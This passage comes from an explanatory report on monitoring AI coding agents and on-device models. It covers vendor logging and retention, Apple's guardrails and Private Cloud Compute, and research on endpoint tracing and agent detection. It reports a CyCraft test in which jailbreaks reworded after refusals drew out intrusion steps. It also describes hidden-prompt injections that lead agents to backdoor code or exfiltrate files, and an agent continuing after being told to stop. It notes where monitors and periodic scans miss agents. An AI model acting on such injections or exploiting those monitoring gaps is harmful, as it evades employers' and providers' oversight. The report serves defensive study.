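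The method works only if EDR can observe Codex. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the laptop's operating system enforces the sandbox around Codex's commands. The commands therefore run where EDR can record them, unlike code in Cowork's virtual machine. A virtual machine usually isolates code more strongly, so a company choosing between the two designs has to weigh that isolation against being able to monitor what the agent does.

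The table compares the main records that employers and users can get.

| Record | What it contains | Where it is | Who can use it | By default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cowork's local history | Conversations from local sessions | User's computer | User | On |
| Compliance API, local Cowork and Claude Code sessions | Prompts, responses, tool calls and text results | Anthropic's servers, for six years | Enterprise customers | Off until the Primary Owner enables it |
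| Cowork's OpenTelemetry export | Tool use, approvals, costs and folder paths, with content optional | Customer's own system | Team and Enterprise customers | Off, then metadata only |
| Cursor's audit log | Sign-ins and administrative changes, without prompts or code | Cursor's servers, with optional copies elsewhere | Enterprise customers | On |
| Cursor's OpenTelemetry export | Usage and activity, with conversations optional | Customer's own system | Enterprise customers | Off until the customer adds a destination |
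| Codex's compliance logs | Prompts, responses, user, time and model | OpenAI's servers, for 30 days | Enterprise and Edu customers | On |
| Codex's OpenTelemetry export | Approvals, tool results and network decisions, with prompts optional | Customer's own system | Anyone who configures it | Off |

No row gives the employer a complete account of what happened on the laptop. The fullest records contain what passed between the program and the model, and the exports contain what the program reported about itself.

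### Zero data retention

Some customers pay for zero-data-retention (ZDR) contracts, under which the provider stores neither the prompt nor the response once the request is complete. This deliberately leaves the provider with less to review later, though its classifiers can still check each exchange as it happens.

If researchers discover a new way of hiding malware in innocent-looking requests, a provider that keeps traffic for 30 days can search the previous 30 days for accounts that used it, while a provider with zero data retention (ZDR) can look only for later uses.

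The contracts have exceptions that vary by product. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that ZDR is available for much of its developer service and, under a separate arrangement, for Claude Code on the Enterprise plan. Other Team and Enterprise apps, including Cowork, don't qualify. ZDR customers can also use features the contract doesn't cover without getting an error message. Anthropic lets them use batch processing, for instance, which stores data for 29 days. Even under ZDR, OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because it is legally required to report such material.

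Running a tool locally can improve privacy, because where a tool runs can decide whether zero data retention (ZDR) covers it. Anthropic's bash tool runs commands on the customer's machine and qualifies for ZDR. Anthropic's code execution tool runs code in containers on the company's side and doesn't qualify, because the company can retain data from those containers for up to 30 days.

Zero data retention (ZDR) can also leave the employer without its own record, because Anthropic's Compliance API doesn't capture Claude Code sessions under ZDR. If an investigator requests one of these sessions by its identifier, the system returns the same "not found" error as for a session that never existed. An employer that wants both ZDR and an audit trail has to build the trail itself, for example by exporting events to its own servers.

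The two companies have disagreed publicly about whether their strongest models need an exception to ZDR. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's plan to keep offering ZDR with Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for businesses that wanted to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both companies say, however, that checking each exchange alone is a weak safeguard. Anthropic gives the example of criminals using a company's stolen credentials, who are hard to spot without a record of normal use. OpenAI also cites an agent that continues after the user has told it to stop. Both companies now propose records held by the customer, which could restore some of the provider's ability to detect such cases but would make that detection depend on storage the customer controls.

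### How far to trust the documentation

Anthropic's articles about Cowork are inconsistent, and even a careful employer could misunderstand what is logged. The safety article lists only Cowork on mobile and the web as captured by the Compliance API, while other Anthropic articles include the desktop app. The October architecture article says that Cowork runs in the cloud by default, but the article for administrators says that cloud sessions are off by default on Enterprise plans. Two descriptions of the OpenTelemetry export direct administrators to different settings menus. Timing may explain some of these differences, since Anthropic revised the articles repeatedly as the product changed. An organisation that approved or rejected Cowork in June would have had to check the articles again in August and October.

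The articles also describe how the software should behave. An administrator could check whether it does by running a session whose every step is known in advance and comparing the transcript, the exported events and the EDR record with what happened. No vendor reports such a test on its pages, or gives the share of sessions that its logs miss.

Vendors document in detail which records customers can fetch, but say little about what their own staff and classifiers can see in the same session. This is the biggest gap in these pages. Anthropic cautions that it may still have stored a record of a message its system labels "not captured", because its policies withhold some content from the Compliance API. An employer therefore can't tell from its own transcript what Anthropic knows about a session, or whether any of Anthropic's checks flagged it.

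## What vendors document about models that run on the device

When a model runs on a phone or laptop, its developer receives no requests to inspect, so safeguards have to ship with the model, the operating system or the app. Apple documents such a system in some detail, and also documents a server it built so that its own staff can't read what users send to it.

### Apple's models on phones and Macs

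In June 2026 Apple announced its third generation of models, which it developed with Google. Two of them run on the device, and three larger ones run on servers. Of the on-device models, AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters, the learned numbers that determine a model's output. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time. The device keeps the whole model in flash storage and loads the parts it needs for each prompt into its much smaller working memory.

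The on-device model a person gets depends on their hardware. In a thread on Apple's developer forum, *Foundation Model Variation within the same iOS different hardware*, Apple's staff said that the larger model needs a device such as an iPhone 17 Pro, or a Mac with an M3 chip and at least 12 GB of memory. Other supported devices run the smaller one. Two phones with the same version of iOS can therefore behave differently, and safety test results from one may not apply to the other.

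Apps use Apple's on-device model through the Foundation Models framework, which Apple opened to developers in 2025. The developer writes the instructions and can supply tools, such as a function that looks up a customer. The framework runs the same kind of agent loop as Codex, but nothing has to leave the phone between steps. Apple (2025) recommended the first version for tasks such as summarising text and extracting names, and warned that it was not designed as a chatbot for general knowledge.

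iOS 27 and macOS 27 made it easier to build agents. Apple's *What’s new in the Foundation Models framework* (2026), a talk for developers, introduced a rebuilt on-device model that is better at logic and tool calling, a tool that searches the device's own index of content, and sessions that can change their instructions, tools and model partway through. Mac users can also call the model from shell scripts with the `fm` command. The iOS 27.2 update of October 2026 lets Siri recall earlier conversations, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27.2 Features* (2026).

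Other developers have connected the model to outside services. On Apple's *Foundation Models* forum, one of them offers a free kit that links it through MCP to Slack, GitHub, calendars and contacts. In an app built with this kit, the model can choose each action without any AI company receiving the prompt. Slack would still have its own record of any message the agent posted there.

### Which requests leave the phone

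A user can't assume that an Apple Intelligence feature runs on the device. 9to5Mac reported Apple's list of features that rely on server models: Siri AI, several photo-editing tools, Image Playground, some actions in the Shortcuts app, and any developer's app that uses Apple's servers. Apple also assigns agentic tool use to its most capable server model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, so the requests most like an agent's work are among the most likely to leave the phone.

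The limit on how much text a model can consider at once also pushes work towards the server. Apple's sample code gives the on-device limit as 8,192 tokens (the word fragments that models process), while the server model accepts 32,000. If each of the forty invoices in the earlier example took 500 tokens, all forty would take 20,000, so an app would have to use the server model to process them together.

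Apple demonstrated the switch from an on-device model to a server model with a crafts app. The on-device model analyses a user's photos of origami and saves its notes. When the user picks an idea to develop, the session moves to the server model, which receives the full context of the analysis. Apple advises developers to "consider privacy boundaries" when they design such a switch, so developers largely decide what to disclose. They can also use Claude or Gemini through the same framework, in which case Anthropic or Google receives the request, as with any hosted model.

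Users can check where a request ran. A developer investigating a Siri failure exported the Apple Intelligence Report from an iPhone, which listed Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system, as where the failed step had run.

### Guardrails, contracts and feedback

Apple trains its on-device model to handle sensitive subjects cautiously and uses separate software, called guardrails, to check both the prompt and the response. If the guardrails find something unsafe, the app receives an error instead of an answer.

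Apple staff told a developer in *Apple's PCC + Foundation Models* that the company counts how often an app calls the model but doesn't log inputs or outputs. The reply predates iOS 27, and its assurance that the framework never uses Apple's servers is no longer true. When the guardrails block a request for bomb-making instructions, nobody at Apple gets an alert. If someone rewords the request a hundred times, Apple records only a hundred more calls, whereas a hosted model's provider could read every attempt and suspend the account.

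The app's developer may be able to see much more, because the app handles both the prompt and the response. The app could send both to the developer's server, since "on-device" describes only where the model runs. The same is true of other companies' local models. Google's Gemini Nano runs in the Chrome browser and on some Android phones, where apps call it through a shared system service named AICore. A website that uses Chrome's model receives the response in the page and can upload it. Microsoft's Phi Silica, which runs on Windows machines with a dedicated AI chip, returns its responses to the app that called it.

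Apple relies on contracts to control what developers do with the model. A clause reproduced in Law Insider's *Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples* requires developers to follow Apple's acceptable-use requirements and "maintain reasonable guardrails" in support of them. Apple (2025) extends the same requirements to adapters, small add-ons that developers train to specialise the model. The legal notice for the `fm` command forbids programmatic use that Apple hasn't expressly permitted. In *Is programmatic use of fm serve from a distributed macOS app permitted?*, a developer asks whether this rules out a coding agent that calls Apple's models through the command's built-in local server.

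In its separate terms for users, Apple reserves the right to investigate violations and cut off access, and may judge what is unreasonable from the volume, frequency and pattern of use. A company can measure these without reading prompts. The measurements could help it detect a script that makes thousands of requests, but not a person who makes one dangerous request.

Apple depends on developers to send it the conversation so that it can find out why the model failed. *logFeedbackAttachment(sentiment:issues:desiredOutput:)* describes the function that packages a session for this purpose. The package includes the session's transcript, the developer's comments and, after an error, any rejected text that the framework removed from the transcript. The developer saves the package and submits it through Apple's Feedback Assistant. Apple's framework team warns on the forum that without the transcript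 it "can hardly take any action".

This arrangement gives Apple a skewed sample of failures. Developers complain when guardrails block something harmless, because their apps stop working. One reported in *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data* that the on-device model refused to discuss the snooker player Judd Trump. Another could not get mainstream political news summarised. Someone who has obtained instructions for a crime has no reason to tell Apple that the guardrails failed. Apple said that it adjusted the guardrails in iOS 26.4 to reduce false positives and was continuing to do so in iOS 27. That may well have been the right correction, but Apple could not learn from developers' complaints whether it had gone too far. It would have to find out through its own tests or from outside researchers.

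### Independent tests of the guardrails

The security company CyCraft tested Apple's on-device model in June 2025, shortly after Apple opened it to developers. CyCraft's *A First Look* (2025) describes three sets of attacks, which the company ran against the model on a MacBook Pro with a test version of macOS 26. The company also ran them against other small models.

| Attack | Prompts | Apple's model | GPT-4.1-nano | Llama-3.2-3B |
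|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak: getting the model to produce forbidden content | 2,280 | 99.5% | 95.7% | 92.9% |
| Prompt injection: overriding the developer's instructions | 196 | 70.4% | 69.5% | 55.1% |
| Prompt extraction: making the model reveal those instructions | 300 | 75.9% | 51.7% | 44.1% |

Higher scores indicate safer behavior. The jailbreak figure is an average score for how well the model resisted. CyCraft gave full marks whenever the guardrails blocked a request, so guardrails that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The test did not measure how often they blocked harmless requests.

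The model did much worse against prompt injection, which matters more for agents. About 58 of the 196 attempts succeeded. When CyCraft followed Apple's advice to put key words of the safety instructions in capitals, the model resisted about 11 more. But CyCraft placed these attacks in the user's own prompt and did not test instructions hidden in a file or a tool's result, which are the greater danger to an agent that reads other people's documents.

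CyCraft then took 50 harmful requests and had a second model repeatedly rewrite each one based on the replies from Apple's model. Many ended up presented as research or simulations. For example, a request for a plan to hack a government database became a request for a framework for security exercises, and Apple's model supplied intrusion steps. CyCraft's staff judged that 13 of the 50 attacks produced technical detail that an attacker might find useful, and that five more were unclear.

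The guardrails stopped nearly all of the fixed jailbreak prompts but let through about a quarter of the attacks that were adapted after each refusal. An attacker with a Mac can keep trying this way without Apple seeing the failed attempts. Still, CyCraft itself judged what was "useful", and much of the material was of a kind that security professionals also use.

Apple has since replaced the model, so these figures don't apply to current devices. For the new generation, Apple says it has separate guardrail models for different languages and had native speakers run attacks to find weaknesses. It reported "significant progress" on safety but published no safety scores with the announcement.

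### A server that its operator can't read

A company can also give up the ability to see what its own servers process. Apple did this with Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which it introduced in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone. A large model normally needs the unencrypted request to answer it. Researchers can run models on encrypted data, but one such system, THOR, produces only about 0.2 tokens a second, according to *OpenPcc* (2026), so a 300-token answer would take about 25 minutes. Apple instead decrypts the request inside a server that it has tried to make inaccessible to everyone, including its own staff.

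Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains how a request travels from a phone to Apple's servers. The phone obtains a list of available servers and checks cryptographic proof of the software each one is running. It encrypts the request only for servers whose software matches an entry in a public log that Apple can't alter unnoticed. Another company relays the request and hides the phone's internet address. A single-use token proves the request is legitimate without tying it to a particular user. The server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

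Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) omits the tools that administrators normally use to look inside a server, including a remote shell and general-purpose logging. Only measurements that Apple specified in advance can leave the machine. This limits what the provider can see more than zero data retention does, since zero data retention still lets a provider's classifiers raise an alert against a known account.

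If the fraudsters who write 25 payment reminders on each of 200 devices used PCC, all 5,000 reminders would pass through servers under Apple's control. Apple still could not discover that the reminders shared a bank account, because its staff can't read them and the server doesn't keep them for comparison. In this respect, Apple would have the same blind spot as if the model had run on the phones.

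Some safeguards still work because they don't require anyone to read or store the request. PCC filters its output. A developer reported that it refused to extract the name, depth and position of sunken warships from Wikipedia articles but answered a similar question about a ship lost in a cyclone. PCC also limits how much each device can use it. In a log from a test version of iOS 27.2, another developer found a limit of 320 requests in 24 hours, apparently for one kind of Siri request. Such limits hinder mass automation, but 25 reminders per phone would fall far below them.

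*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* compares PCC with similar systems from Google and Meta. Meta runs another model inside the protected area to check whether summaries of WhatsApp messages comply with its standards. OpenAI has described a future system in which automated checks could refer serious cases, such as threats to someone's life, to a small team of human reviewers. The essay argues that such an exception would probably not stay narrow, because a provider that can see messages matching certain criteria can widen the criteria. It suggests that providers publish verifiable counts of how often they use the exception. Users could then check how often it was used, but not whether each use was justified.

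The privacy guarantee also has weak points. According to the essay, researchers broke protected computing systems from Intel, AMD and Nvidia with less than $1,000 of equipment, although they needed physical access to the machines. The relay companies could identify users if they colluded with Apple. Outsiders can inspect the programs that run on PCC, but they can't fully confirm that they match Apple's published source code. Even so, the essay rates Apple's design as the most advanced of the three. According to *OpenPcc*, Google's equivalent is difficult to verify.

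Since June 2026, PCC has also run in Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that AFM 3 Cloud Pro, the model for agentic work, runs there on Nvidia chips, with protections from Intel, Nvidia and Google. Apple still controls the software and keeps a tamper-evident register of the hardware. Apple also said the system would gain its full protections gradually over the summer, so the earliest users had weaker guarantees than the design specifies.

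### What local models can do as agents

These blind spots matter more when the unobserved models are more capable. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The average gap on that index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

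The lag may be longer in practice. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, so the private benchmarks probably better reflect how it performs on unfamiliar work.

Both estimates concern the best open-weight models, whatever hardware they need. Apple compressed its 2025 on-device model to about 2 bits per parameter, so its 3 billion parameters took up roughly 0.75 GB. A model with a trillion parameters would need 500 GB of memory even at 4 bits each, far more than any phone or ordinary laptop has. The four-month lag therefore applies to someone with a powerful workstation or rented servers, and is much longer for someone running models on a phone.

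Apple's choices also support this, since it reserves agentic work for its largest server model. The developer who asked about shipwrecks found that the on-device model, on its most permissive setting, never refused but made up facts. An agent that makes up a supplier's total is of little use to an accountant, but it may be good enough for a fraudster writing payment reminders. Macs with more memory can run larger models. Apple's *WWDC26 Highlights* (2026) includes a session on running local agents with MLX, Apple's software for running models on its own chips.

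The most capable open-weight models can already do serious harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which one of them, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser by studying security fixes that developers had published but not yet sent to users. Each attack needed only one click from the victim.

### Updating and withdrawing a local model

Apple can still change a model that runs on users' phones. It delivers new models and guardrails with its software, and its terms allow it to alter or disable any Apple Intelligence feature without notice. One developer reported in *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?* that requests which had worked for weeks began to fail around the release of iOS 26.5. Developers must also retrain the adapters they use to specialise the base model each time Apple releases a new version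 of it.

If researchers found a reliable way around the guardrails, Apple could send a fix to every device that installs updates. Its main difficulty would be discovering the problem, because it has no past prompts to search.

Once someone downloads an open-weight model, its developer has no records of how it is used and cannot send a fix. Anyone who fine-tunes the model can keep their version indefinitely, even if they trained it to stop refusing harmful requests.

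Apple's own on-device model and open-weight models can now run in the same Mac app. Apple's framework accepts open-weight models through MLX, and a developer can swap one in with few other code changes. The guardrail settings belong to Apple's model, so the replacement may have only the protections that the model's developer trained into it and any the app adds. An employer's network monitoring would not detect the swap, though endpoint detection and response (EDR) software might record the multi-gigabyte download. Outsiders rarely learn that such a model exists unless its owner leaves a local runtime such as Ollama open to the internet.

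## Controlled experiments on seeing agents from the endpoint

An employer can learn more than an outsider about the agents on its laptops because it can install monitoring software there. Since August 2025, researchers have tested software for reconstructing what a known agent did and for detecting unapproved agents. In both cases, the records go to whoever controls the machine, so the provider regains visibility into the agents' activity only if the employer shares them.

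### The semantic gap

Suppose a developer asks an agent to tidy up some code. While looking up documentation, the agent opens a web page containing a hidden instruction and then adds a back door to the program. The agent's log shows that a script ran successfully, and the operating system's log shows a shell writing to a file. Neither log is enough for an investigator to tell that a harmless request turned into a harmful act. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls the gap between these two kinds of record the "semantic gap".

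Application traces help show an agent's intent because they contain prompts, model replies and tool calls. But they cover only programs whose developers built in the recording, so they usually miss what happens inside a script that the agent writes and runs. System traces record what that script does, but not its purpose. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) compared eight ways of placing controls on agents and found that monitoring in the kernel, the core of the operating system, covers the most kinds of action but captures the least meaning, while tool-call records have the opposite strengths.

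An experiment in *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared application tracing with kernel-level monitoring on the same task. An agent started a script that wrote a temporary file and renamed it. A separate program, which the agent had not started, later read the file. Langfuse, a tool for tracing AI applications, recorded the agent's part of the work but did not link it to the second program. Agent-Warden runs in the kernel and marks every process that descends from the agent, every file those processes write, and every process that reads one of those files. It rebuilt the whole chain in all 120 runs, 30 for each of two versions of the software on each of two machines, and slowed the work by 0.2% to 3.5%.

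But Agent-Warden records no prompts, so an investigator could establish that the agent's file had reached the second program but not why the agent wrote it. The team also scripted the chain in advance and checked each result by hand against the chain it expected. The 120 successes therefore show that the mechanism is reliable on a known case, but not that it would help someone who doesn't know what to look for.

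### Reading prompts and system events together

AgentSight is meant to close the gap by collecting both kinds of record from outside the agent's code. It uses eBPF, a Linux facility for running small monitoring programs in the kernel. Before loading each program, the kernel checks that it will finish and won't corrupt memory.

An agent encrypts the prompts it sends to a hosted model and decrypts the replies. AgentSight attaches probes to the encryption and decryption functions to copy the readable text before it is encrypted or after it is decrypted. Other probes record when a program starts, opens a file or makes a network connection. A busy computer produces many such events, so a filter in the kernel tracks the agent's process tree and discards events from other processes.

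AgentSight then uses three clues to match system events to the model replies that led to them. The first is descent, since a command that the agent started will have the agent as a parent or grandparent process. The second is timing, with a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the reply. The third is matching text. If the reply names a file or web address and a system event soon afterwards contains the same name, the two probably belong together. AgentSight sends the combined log to a second language model, which is instructed to act as a security analyst and returns a written explanation and a confidence score.

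In the invoice task from earlier, this could reveal the upload that is missing from the provider's transcript. The altered helper module uploads the invoices from within the script's process, so the upload would appear in the agent's process tree, alongside a user request that mentions only totals and an email. The second model would still have to notice that the user hadn't asked for the upload.

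Zheng and colleagues tried AgentSight on three problems. In the first, a coding agent was told to build a program whose README led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent followed the prompt and sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model reported an attack with high confidence because the agent's actions did not fit its stated goal. In another test, a research agent kept calling a search tool with the same wrong arguments, and the second model identified the loop. The third test followed six coding agents working together, and the 3,153 merged events showed that they delayed each other by locking the same files.

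These are demonstrations with no matching set of harmless sessions, so a monitor that flagged every session as an attack would also have passed the first test. Zheng and colleagues give no false-alarm rate. Based on the earlier base-rate arithmetic, that rate largely determines whether anyone can use such a monitor on thousands of sessions a day.

### Labels that outlast the agent

AgentSight's clues stop working when an action is delayed. An agent might save a script, schedule it to run every hour, and exit. An hour later, the system's scheduler starts the script. The script's process is not descended from the agent's, and it starts long after the half-second window has ended.

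*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by attaching the link to the files. When its kernel probes detect a new prompt on its way to a model, they assign it a number. The process that sent the prompt carries that number as a label, and any process it starts inherits the label. If a labelled process writes a file, the kernel program stores the label against the file. Any process that later opens the file picks up the label, however much time has passed and whoever started the process. Network connections carry labels too. Each event therefore arrives with the number of the prompt that led to it, so the software doesn't have to infer the connection from timing.

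Labels can spread too far. If a backup program opens a script that the agent wrote, it may pick up the agent's label, and its later activity could look like the agent's. AgentLoupe limits this by giving each independent prompt a fresh label and recording only a cross-reference to the old one. It also blocks some transfers between sessions, and users can set labels to expire.

Bao and colleagues tested two delayed attacks. In one, an agent installed a scheduled script that later opened a connection to an attacker. AgentLoupe traced the connection back to the prompt behind the script through 165 log entries. In the other, an agent wrote a harmful instruction into a file that coding agents read when they start, and an agent in a later session followed it. AgentLoupe connected the two sessions through the file, using 126 entries. A language model that read the linked records rated both cases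 at threat level 5, with confidence scores of 0.95 and 0.90.

Bao and colleagues say AgentSight would have missed both links. That follows from AgentSight's design and is probably right, but they did not run AgentSight on the two attacks, and they list such a comparison as future work. They also say they haven't measured how often labels spread to unrelated activity or fail to reach related activity.

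They ran AgentSight on the same machine to compare speed. The table shows how much longer Claude Code took to finish each task with monitoring on. The two teams used similar tasks on different code.

| Task | AgentSight, tested by Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, tested by Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe without labels | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studying a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
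| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a program | 0.4% | 1.7% | −0.1% | 7.7% |
| Average | 2.9% | 2.9% | 1.6% | 6.7% |

The two averages for AgentSight agree, which is somewhat reassuring, but the individual figures are noisy. The −0.1% must be chance, because monitoring can't make a compiler faster. Each figure rests on three runs in the first study and five in the second, and a hosted model's reply time varies between runs. Even so, the slowdown looks small enough that it alone would not stop an employer from using either system.

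Platform and model are bigger obstacles. Both teams tested on Linux, while many office laptops run Windows or macOS. Both also tested agents with hosted models, whose providers already receive the prompts. A local runtime such as Ollama normally answers other programs on the same machine without encryption, so probes on the encryption functions would have nothing to copy. Monitoring software could read those prompts another way, but neither paper tests this. The experiments therefore provide the least evidence about fully local agents, where the provider loses the most visibility.

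Where the method does work, it gives the employer the full text of what staff write to the model. An employee who chose a local agent so that fewer people could read the prompts may find that the employer can read them instead.

### An agent and its behavioural twin

AgentSight can follow an agent only once its program has been identified, but an employer may not know that a laptop has an agent on it. Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, an open-source program for Windows, to find such agents. Every hour, it scans the laptop's running programs, network connections, settings, installed software and traces of past use, and compares them with a catalog of 39 AI tools and 184 entries for AI services. It doesn't read prompts or the contents of files. If it finds an unapproved agent, it shows the user a notice to acknowledge and leaves the agent running.

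Product names don't help identify home-made agents, since Windows may show only that Python is running. Security software often judges unfamiliar programs by their behavior, but this can mistake ordinary developer tools for agents. The pattern that seems typical of agents is staying connected to a remote service and running commands between messages. A package installer that downloads code and runs a set-up script does the same, as does a code editor with a built-in terminal.

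Canale and Soulis turn this into an argument about pairs of programs. Here β(p) is everything a detector can observe about the behaviour of a program p, such as its child processes and the timing of its connections, and ι(p) is its identity, meaning the names of the software and of the services it contacts. Programs a and b are behavioural twins if β(a) = β(b) but ι(a) ≠ ι(b). A detector that uses only behaviour must treat the two alike, by the earlier argument about identical records. If a is an agent and b is not, the detector either misses a or raises a false alarm about b.

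Such a pair is easy to construct. One test agent is a short Python script that contacts Anthropic's model service every five seconds and runs a harmless shell command each time. For comparison, the researchers pointed the same script at PyPI, the public index of Python packages. This version starts the same processes and connects at the same intervals, but involves no AI.

Agent Detector separates them by checking which service is at the other end of the connection. Anthropic publishes a range of network addresses that it uses only for its own service, so a connection to that range is good evidence by itself. OpenAI, Mistral and several others use shared delivery networks, so for these Agent Detector checks the Windows DNS cache, a short-lived list of recently looked-up site names and their addresses. A match is weak evidence, because another site may have the same address. The detector reports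 a probable agent only if the connected process has also started a shell or a similar program.

Canale and Soulis acknowledge that the twin argument is limited because exact twins are rare outside a laboratory. A model's reply arrives in a stream of small pieces, and an agent often runs a command just after the stream ends. A detector that measured this timing might separate real agents from real installers without knowing the name of the service. Nobody has yet tested such a detector against Agent Detector.

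### Twelve agents and nine harmless workloads

The researchers ran the experiment on one Windows 11 laptop belonging to Canale. They wrote 12 synthetic agents in Python, Node.js and PowerShell. The agents contacted real services, mostly with an invalid key, so the services refused every request and no model ran. Some agents used an MCP server, an automated browser or a stand-in for a local model. Three other programs were AI components but not complete agents, such as a script that contacts a model but has no tools.

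The nine harmless workloads included three behavioural twins and five ordinary developer tasks, such as installing a package or building a program. The ninth ran the version-control program git in a session that had inherited a setting for an AI service without using it.

In each test, the program had eight seconds to settle before Agent Detector scanned the laptop three times in 24 seconds. Three simpler detectors ran for comparison. One looked for the names of known AI programs. Another flagged any interpreter, such as Python, that had started a shell and had an open connection on the port normally used for encrypted web traffic. The third and broadest applied the same rule to every program. The researchers repeated each test five times with an ordinary user's permissions and counted a program as detected if the detector caught it in most runs.

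| Detector | Agents caught (of 12) | Harmless workloads flagged (of 9) | Precision, with 95% interval | Recall, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0.00 (0.00–0.26) |
| Behaviour, interpreters only | 9 | 4 | 0.69 (0.39–0.91) | 0.75 (0.43–0.95) |
| Behaviour, any program | 10 | 4 | 0.71 (0.42–0.92) | 0.83 (0.52–0.98) |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 1.00 (0.74–1.00) | 1.00 (0.74–1.00) |

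Precision is the share of flagged programs that were agents, and recall is the share of agents that the detector flagged. Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and the package installation. Both missed the agent with the local model, which made no outside connection, and the agent that drove a browser instead of a shell. On the researchers' laptop, the broader rule correctly flagged Claude Code but also flagged the VS Code editor and the Windows desktop program.

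Agent Detector found the local agent because a program was listening on the port that Ollama normally uses. An employer can therefore learn that a laptop is running a local model, though not what anyone asked it, even in this arrangement, where the provider has no information. The detector also reported all three AI components.

The perfect scores overstate the detector's performance, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. Two of the 12 agents, one using OpenAI's service and one that connected only intermittently, appeared in only three of the five runs. The researchers had also used the same tests to improve the software. An early version flagged the harmless git workload. The next version missed all four agents whose providers use shared delivery networks, because it searched the DNS cache incorrectly. The researchers corrected both faults and reran the tests, so for those five cases the results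 show that the fixes worked but give little evidence of how the detector would perform on programs it hadn't been tested on.

A separate check used the real AI software on the laptop. Agent Detector reported the expected status for all nine tools on the researchers' list, including Claude Code, which was running, and uninstalled programs that had left folders behind. One of the nine was not installed but shared a folder with another tool, and Agent Detector correctly reported nothing for it after the researchers corrected the catalog. The list came from a script that reads much the same sources as Agent Detector, so an error in those sources could have made both wrong.

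The researchers used an AI coding agent to run the tests, and Agent Detector at first attributed one test program to that agent, which had indeed started it. They had to launch each test through an intermediate program to keep the test programs separate from the coding agent.

### What periodic scans miss

In each test, Agent Detector scanned within seconds of the agent starting. An hourly scan on a working laptop will rarely run that soon after an agent starts, and two further experiments measured how much this timing matters.

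In the first experiment, the researchers ran agents that kept one connection open to OpenAI, Mistral, OpenRouter or Groq, and scanned every 15 seconds for six minutes, three times for each service. All 12 connections stayed open throughout, but Windows drops names from the DNS cache after a few minutes at most. Agent Detector could name the service in 168 of 288 scans, and never later than 295 seconds after the start. OpenAI's cache entries last no more than a minute, and Agent Detector could name the service for 55 seconds in one repetition, ten seconds in another and not at all in the third. An hourly scan would usually miss an agent that holds such a connection open for an hour. Connections to Anthropic's own address range don't have this problem, so whether an employer can find an agent depends partly on how the provider has set up its network.

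The second experiment used an agent that called Anthropic's service every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds after each call. The researchers ran 40 scans at random intervals over about seven minutes. The agent had a connection open during 18 scans, and Agent Detector reported it in 15 of the 40 (37.5%, with a 95% interval of 23% to 54%).

If each scan has an independent chance p of catching the agent, the chance that at least one of n scans catches it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.375, two scans catch it 61% of the time, five scans 90%, and seven scans 96%. The uncertainty in p greatly affects how many scans are needed. To reach 95%, an employer would need 12 scans if p is 0.23, but only four if it is 0.54.

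Only scans made while the agent is working count, so at one scan an hour, seven scans take about seven hours of agent use. If an employee runs the agent for ten minutes a day, an hourly scan has a one-in-six chance of falling within those minutes, and the daily chance of detection is about 6%. Over 20 working days, the chance of detecting the agent at least once is about 73% if the employee runs it at varying times.

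Agent Detector is less likely to catch an intermittent agent behind a shared delivery network, because it must find a connection and a shell at the same instant. The two coincided in four of the 40 scans. At that rate (p = 0.1), an employer would need 29 scans for a 95% chance of detecting the agent at least once.

The formula fails if the scans are not independent, and regular timing can make them completely dependent. An hour is an exact multiple of ten seconds, so if both the agent and the scanner kept perfect time, every hourly scan would fall at the same point in the agent's cycle. The scanner would detect the agent every time or never. The chance of at least one detection would still be 37.5% after seven scans, and running more would not raise it.

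In the main experiment, scans detected the intermittent agent in three of five runs with ordinary permissions but in none of five runs with administrator permissions, even though those permissions should have made detection easier. Timing caused the difference, because the third scan caught the agent if the scan began less than about 26 seconds into the test and missed it if the scan began up to a second later. The five administrator runs were in effect one observation repeated five times.

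Network engineers have long known about this problem. Paxson (1998), in *Framework for IP Performance Metrics*, warns that sampling at fixed intervals may record only part of a repeating pattern, and recommends random intervals. If the gaps between measurements follow an exponential distribution, nobody can predict the next measurement and the sample is unbiased. Agent Detector could add a random delay to its schedule, which would let repeated scans add up as the formula assumes. The delay would not help detect an agent that starts and finishes between two scans.

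Continuous recording would help detect short-lived agents. Windows can log new processes, network connections and the names that programs look up, and EDR products collect similar data. A rule that fires when a program looks up an AI service and then starts a shell would combine identity with behaviour without depending on the DNS cache. Canale and Soulis suggest this approach but did not test it. Continuous recording would also produce far more data than an hourly scan.

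Scanning more often would still miss some agents. Agent Detector can't recognise a service if it is missing from the catalog and no setting on the laptop identifies it. Like all the other detectors, it also missed an agent inside WSL 2, which runs Linux in a virtual machine on Windows. Processes in that virtual machine don't appear in Windows' own tables, and the same limit applies to Cowork's virtual machine. An administrator's scan did find the background service that supports Cowork's virtual machine, but that service runs whether or not anyone is using Cowork.

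### How far small benches go

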